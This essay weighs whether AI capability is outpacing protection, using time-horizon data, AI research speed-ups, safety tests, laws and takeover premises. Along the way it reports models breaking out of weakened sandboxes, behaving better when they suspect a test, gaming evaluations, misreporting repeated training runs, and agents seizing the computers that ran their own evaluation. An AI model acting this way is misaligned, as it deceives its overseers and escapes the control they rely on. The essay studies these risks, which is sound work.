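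In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These figures imply a hazard rate of about 4 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent a year in the next two. Most of the risk was therefore more than a year away, which matters if protection can speed up. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and people would make it safe, so he isn't just repeating an old opinion. His warning has a date and a reasonably clear definition, which most outpacing arguments lack. It is still one person's judgement, and the evidence behind it needs separate checking.

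### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models software tasks and times how long people take on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

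| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours |

The horizon grew 24-fold from o1 to Mythos in under a year and a half, doubling roughly every four months. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. Those errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

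*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

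Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same objection with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas benchmark-based estimates implied six hours or more. Part of the difference arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster.

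The choice of required success rate also explains some of it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so raising the required rate from about half to 80 per cent cuts the horizon from hours to minutes. But in March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent, so performance on real work was also improving fast.

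If the 16 minutes doubled every four months, AI would reach a full working day at 80 per cent success around the middle of 2028. If it doubled once a year, that would take until late 2031. Naam finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, which supports the later date. Results on freelance work suggest faster progress. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. By November Christiano was citing about 40 per cent on what seems to be the same test.

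### How much AI speeds up AI research

People worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On the simplest reading, the models would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

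The main public evidence is that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

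There are good objections. Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. METR's defenders answer that the scores were not its main evidence, but outsiders cannot check the rest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

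Even Ord's lower figure is more than some specialists expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

AI's results are less impressive in tests of whether it can do research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after adjusting for how much it slowed training, or 35 per cent on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

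Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing. Sol's report didn't mention them. Somebody therefore had to check every result, which made the models' help less valuable.

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half the budget for AI models unspent. The reviewers could have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the attempts, but this doesn't explain the unspent money.

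These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff said most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by late summer 2026, agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour but seldom did high-level planning. People still choose the directions, so their judgement limits how fast the loop can run. That limit could weaken quickly, because Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on this kind of task than models would have a year earlier.

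### Better scores on safety tests

The clearest improvement in protection appears in Anthropic's tests of its models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. When Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

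Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice a suspicion that it was being tested. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. In 2025, models were already fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. The best model rated a test transcript as more likely to be a test than a real one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

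This weakens the sandbox figures. Suppose a model suspects a test in 92 per cent of runs and always behaves well in those, but leaves the sandbox in 39 per cent of the rest, the same rate as Mythos 5. Its overall rate is then 0.08 × 39, or 3.1 per cent. That is a twelvefold improvement on Mythos 5's score, even though the model behaves no better when it doesn't suspect a test.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 scored almost as well while voicing suspicion less often, but the headline figure isn't enough to rule it out. A developer could report misbehaviour separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion, and compare both with ordinary use. This would still miss any suspicion the model didn't express.

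A related objection is that many safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' safety scores with their general capability. Scores on several safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, tracked capability very closely, so a company could report "safety progress" just by making its model bigger. Scores on other benchmarks did not, and more capable models got worse safety scores on one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons.

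In 2025 many of the same researchers published *The MASK Benchmark*, which separates honesty from accuracy. It first elicits a model's answer to a factual question, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer when pressured to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. So the objection is right about some measures, but better measures show less progress.

An improvement linked to capability can still be valuable. If models became safer simply by becoming more capable, protection would keep pace without extra effort. But recognising a test is also a capability, and the sandbox results raise the possibility that a model's safety score might rise because the model has become better at recognising safety tests.

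### Outside evaluators and laws

Outsiders now review some of the companies' assessments of themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In an outside review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had promised much stronger security and monitoring once its research accelerated by a factor of two. In August it estimated that the acceleration was less than that, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's data. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its sale of shares that it has passed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

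This is some evidence that outside evaluators matter. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that it could require only narrow redactions of their reports (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI agreed to host assessors from METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Because of redactions, evaluators can't always publish the reasons for their conclusions, so readers have to trust the evaluators.

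There are now laws too, although most are recent or still to come. The dates below are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days |
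| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Safeguards for AI in sensitive uses |

At the federal level, six American companies have voluntarily promised to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

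In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for compulsory access for outside auditors. The Illinois audits will begin more than three and a half years later. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, the 13 months left until 2028 will bring as much progress as 26 months did at the old rate. The laws also mostly require companies to disclose what they do, so a company could obey all of them and still release a misaligned model.

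### Whether AI has to be aligned to be useful

Ben Garfinkel offers one of the best reasons to expect protection to speed up by itself. In a 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that capability and alignment tend to advance together, because for many tasks a system that doesn't do what people want is of little use. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tidied a room by throwing everything away, so engineers who want to sell one have to find a way to teach it what its owner cares about.

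The record partly supports him. A company has a reason to fix bad behaviour that it expects customers to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots both more useful and better behaved, even if Nielsen is right that it also sped up the race. thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the autumn of 2026 because of alignment failures.

The reply is that training rewards whatever the human or automated graders accept. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a task earn full marks 30 per cent of the time, while its fakes earn them 50 per cent of the time. Training will then strengthen faking. If better graders let only 10 per cent of fakes through, training will strengthen honest work instead. As tasks get harder, honest attempts succeed less often and fakes become harder to spot, so training can start to favour faking just as the model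 becomes more powerful.

Christiano says something like this is already happening. Models trained for high scores increasingly cheat, and penalising them for it sometimes leads them to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a computer security task attacked the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano expects training on human feedback to break down at some point, and people to depend increasingly on AI to review AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

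Garfinkel's argument therefore works where people can see whether a system has done what they wanted. It gives little reassurance about failures that customers and developers can't see, which are the ones that might lead to a takeover.

The July incident also shows people responding to a smaller failure. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its work on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September and grew faster after the incident. This induced response came within weeks, far faster than any in the record of past warnings. But nobody has shown how much risk the extra work removed, and OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

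### When AI does the safety research

AI could close the gap if it speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up everything else. In one experiment by Anthropic, a weak model had to teach a stronger one which of two chatbot answers was better, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

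When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The copies of Claude had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually suitable because it had a single score to improve, while most alignment problems are much harder to define and measure.

The main reason AI might widen the gap is that it is best at work whose results can be checked automatically, and capability research probably has more of that work than alignment research. Suppose that without help from AI, people would need six more years to build a dangerously capable system and five to learn how to align it, so alignment would arrive a year early. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the capability work can be checked automatically but only 30 per cent of the alignment work can, and that AI makes checkable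 work four times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest.

capability: (0.8 × 6) ÷ 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.4 years

alignment: (0.3 × 5) ÷ 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.9 years

Both programmes speed up, but alignment now finishes a year and a half late. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that "AI will help with safety too" isn't a sufficient answer. One possible remedy is for companies to move more people to the alignment work that AI can't do. If that halved the time this work takes, alignment would need only 2.1 years and would finish first again.

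Trusting the results is a separate problem. If the models doing the safety research are misaligned, or just tend to fake good results, people could wrongly believe they are protected. Epoch's experience with misleading write-ups is a mild example.

### AI as normal technology

Some researchers think the focus on capability is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building a product, getting people to use it and reorganising work around it are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt AI slowly for good reason.

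They also distinguish capability from power. A system can be very intelligent and still do little harm if nobody gives it control over anything important. People can limit what a system has access to, keep records of what it does, and build automatic cut-offs, instead of relying on alignment. Defences should also be placed where an attack would arrive. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether or not the model that wrote it should have refused.

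In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly its effects occur. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable results and what it can do on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience (society's ability to absorb and recover from harm) the most neglected defence.

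Much of this is right, and the evidence since 2025 has supported it. Benchmarks overstated what AI could do inside OpenAI and Google, and agents failed at research that needed judgement. Building resilience also makes sense when we don't know which danger will come first, because secure hospitals and power grids help against criminals, hostile states and rogue AI systems. We can justify it without settling the argument about takeover, so it also partly avoids the evidence dilemma.

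The best reply is that adoption is slow almost everywhere except inside AI companies. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents had a list price of 2,400 dollars in October 2026, up 62 per cent in a month. If a dangerous system comes out of AI research, it won't be delayed even if hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI. A system also doesn't need anyone to give it power if it can take it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they gained control of the computers without anyone deciding to give it to them.

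Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that taking over a cluster of computers is far from taking over a government, and that better limits on access would have stopped the agents. Both points are fair. Their view seems strongest for the economy as a whole and weakest for the few companies where capability, access and speed of adoption are all highest. It would also be harder to defend if AI became good at open-ended work, and the next year or two should provide a lot of evidence on whether that will happen. Christiano sees no sign that progress will slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

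### The verdict, premise by premise

| Premise | How well supported | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The technology will be able to cause an existential catastrophe | Fairly well supported in the long run, but the date is very uncertain. Progress is fast on checkable tasks and weaker where judgement matters | Agents producing research that experts accept, or several years without progress on it |
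| 2. Protection will not be in place by then | Well supported for today. No method is known to align a system whose work people can't check | A method that keeps working as models improve, with equally good behaviour when they don't suspect a test |
| 3. Protection will not speed up enough | Open. Companies reacted to the July incident within weeks, but laws take years | Evidence that safety research is reducing risk, and not only that more people are doing it |
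| 4. Someone or something will use the capability or set it off | Well supported for small failures. A deliberate attempt to take over is still a forecast | Whether cheating becomes rarer or more ambitious as models improve |
| 5. The harm will be existential in scale | Judgement. It depends on whether other AI systems and human institutions could contain a rogue system | Realistic exercises that test whether defenders can do this |
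| 6. Humanity will not recover | More plausible than for pathogens if premise 5 is true, because a system in control could prevent recovery | Proof that people could regain control after losing it for a while |

The argument is weakest at different points for AI and for pathogens. An engineered virus could probably kill millions, but it would have trouble reaching everyone. An AI system powerful enough to defeat every government could easily reach everyone, and a takeover would be hard to reverse. The main doubts about AI are whether companies will build such a system before they can align it, and whether it would try to take control.

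The evidence is strong enough to justify requiring companies to report incidents and measure how much AI is speeding up their research. It also gives some support to costly safeguards or a temporary pause, but that case depends on both how fast the danger is growing and how fast society's ability to manage it is growing, and so far researchers have measured only the first with any success. The most useful missing figure is how much a year of safety research lowers the chance that a model will cause serious harm when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored.
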